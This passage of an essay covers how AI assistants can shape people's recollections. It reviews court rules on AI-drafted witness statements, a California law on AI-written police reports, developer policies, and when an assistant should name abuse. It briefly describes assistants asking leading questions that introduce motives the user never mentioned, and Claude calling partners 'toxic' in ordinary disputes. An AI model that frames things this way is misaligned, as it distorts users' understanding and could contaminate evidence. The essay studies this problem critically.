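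The case for these measures rests on reasoning about source monitoring, not on trials. They also reduce privacy, because an exact quotation about someone's marriage or health reveals more than a vague summary. Deleting records sooner would limit that risk but would also remove the evidence of where an idea came from. Some users will not want to maintain a file on themselves, and they should be able to turn the feature off. For everyone else, the system could store fewer conclusions about the user, since it does not need a theory of their character for tasks such as helping with an email.

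### Court rules on witness statements

Courts have stronger reasons than most institutions to keep a witness's words separate from a machine's. The Supreme Court of New South Wales' *Practice Note SC Gen 23*, as gazetted in January 2025, bans using generative AI to produce the content of affidavits, witness statements and character references, which must reflect the person's own knowledge. It also bans using generative AI to alter, embellish, strengthen, dilute or rephrase a witness's evidence. *Using Gen AI in legal proceedings*, a guide by the law firm Bartier Perry, adds that each document must disclose that generative AI did not generate its content. The Local Court of New South Wales' *Practice Note* has applied the same rules, along with any later amendments, since 12 January 2026.

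England has no specific rule on AI in witness statements. The Civil Justice Council's interim report *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) sets out what the general rules require. In civil cases, a statement should be in the witness's own words if practicable. Practice Direction 57AC sets stricter rules for trial statements in the Business and Property Courts, which hear commercial disputes. It aims to keep lawyers from creating evidence through leading questions, and it bars a statement from going beyond the record of what the witness said.

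The council proposed that lawyers who help prepare trial statements in any civil court should declare that AI did not generate the content. Like the New South Wales ban, the declaration would cover rephrasing, but it would allow transcription. The council also noted that AI-assisted statements could mislead a court unless lawyers had to keep notes or recordings of their interviews with witnesses.

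Respondents to the consultation disagreed about whether witness statements need new safeguards. According to Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses’ use of AI* (2026), the council was still considering "proportionate transparency" and whether existing protections, such as cross-examination, are enough. It planned to publish its final report later in 2026.

These rules mainly control how people draft documents, so they could miss suggestions made before drafting began. Suppose someone discusses a dispute with an assistant for six months and then describes it to a solicitor, who records every word. The solicitor could truthfully declare that AI did not write the statement, even if the assistant had supplied the central interpretation in it. The New South Wales ban on generating content also exempts work that is "merely preparatory" to drafting. To discover earlier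 influence, a solicitor would have to ask whether the witness had discussed the events with an AI system and, if so, obtain the conversation. That would be intrusive, especially for someone who had used the assistant for emotional support.

One safeguard is to record a person's account before they use AI. In a recent rape trial at Lewes Crown Court, it emerged that the complainant had used AI to prepare for the hearing. Their phone contained a summary of what they remembered, followed by questions like those in a cross-examination, with suggested answers. The judge decided this was improper coaching and stopped the case. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision, partly because the complainant had given a recorded police interview long before using AI. The jury could also see the AI material, whereas coaching by a person usually happens in private. The court still held that all witnesses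 "should be firmly discouraged" from preparing with AI. The early interview could not show whether the complainant's memory had changed, but it gave the jury an account that the AI could not have influenced.

Strict rules on wording disadvantage people who struggle to write. A witness with limited English may express themselves more accurately with help, but the ban on rephrasing would forbid that help even if it didn't change the substance. Transcription is a partial alternative because it lets a witness speak instead of writing.

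### AI-written police reports

Police reports raise the same issue across many more documents. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* describes three kinds of tool. Some have the officer type in the relevant facts. Others interview the officer aloud and could ask leading questions, as an assistant could with a user. The most ambitious draft a report from body-camera recordings before the officer has contributed anything.

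California's SB 524, which took effect in January 2026, requires police agencies to label reports that AI wrote in whole or in part. The officer must sign to confirm that the facts are correct. The agency must keep the AI system's first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the system and which recordings it drew on.

The experiments on labels suggest that the notice will do little for an officer's memory, though it tells lawyers and judges what to ask about. The signature may not add much protection either, if reading the draft has already changed what the officer remembers. The stored draft is more useful, because a defence lawyer can compare it with the final report to see what the officer corrected. But it doesn't show what the officer remembered before reading it. The ACLU of Missouri argues that officers should record their own memories before an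 AI-written account can contaminate them. The evidence on early recall is mixed, so such a record might not protect an officer's memory, but it would let a court see whether the officer's story had changed.

### What developers have published

Developers' policies apply to assistants' behaviour in everyday conversations, which no court rule covers. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 to describe how Claude should think and act, says Claude should never try to create false impressions, including through false statements, framing, selective emphasis or misleading implication. It also says Claude should respect people's ability to reason for themselves and offer balanced perspectives where relevant.

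The question "How long has your manager been undermining you?" doesn't clearly fall under the rule on false impressions, because a model can generate it without intent to mislead. The request for balance applies more directly, but it depends on the model detecting that its question contains an opinion.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the guidance now follows five values, including honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI also removed much of its detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgement in situations the instructions don't cover.

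Broad values are harder to audit than a rule such as "Do not introduce a motive the user has not mentioned." Two testers could reasonably disagree about whether a reply respects human agency, but they should usually agree about whether the user's message contained the word "undermining." A developer could keep the broad values and also publish the results of a narrower test.

### When strict neutrality fails

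The case against narrow rules is strongest when someone is in danger. For example, Clare might tell only an assistant that her wife, Sarah, threatens her and throws things. If the assistant only invites her to say more and keeps to her own words, the abuse may go unnamed.

An assistant could therefore depart from neutrality when a user describes violence, threats or another serious risk. It might write, "You've described a threat and a thrown mug, and you say it has happened before. That is abuse, even if she'd had an awful day. Are you safe at the moment?" It could then tell the user how to reach a domestic-violence service. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should likewise always give basic safety information or refer the user to emergency services when life is at risk, whatever restrictions a company has set.

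Neutral phrasing can also fail to help the user who thinks the council is watching them. The assistant should say that the parked vans are weak evidence, and if the user seems frightened or unwell, it should encourage them to talk to someone they trust.

Any such exception will sometimes apply to the wrong people. Claude has told users in ordinary-sounding relationship disputes that their partners were "toxic" or "manipulative", and a model allowed to name abuse might do so more often. The exception should therefore depend on acts the user reports, such as threats or hitting, and not on how upset they sound or which label they use. This would still miss some people. Someone whose partner controls their money and friendships may describe no violence, and may mention each restriction as if it were normal.

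Naming abuse can itself be risky. If Sarah has access to Clare's phone, a stored entry that calls the marriage abusive could put Clare in more danger, so the assistant should ask her before saving anything about it.

Testers can check for both kinds of failure by pairing messages that sound alike but describe different events. For example, one user writes that their partner shouted during an argument about the dishes, and another writes that their partner shouted and blocked the door. An assistant that calls both partners abusive is leading the first user, and one that answers both messages with "What happened next?" is failing the second.
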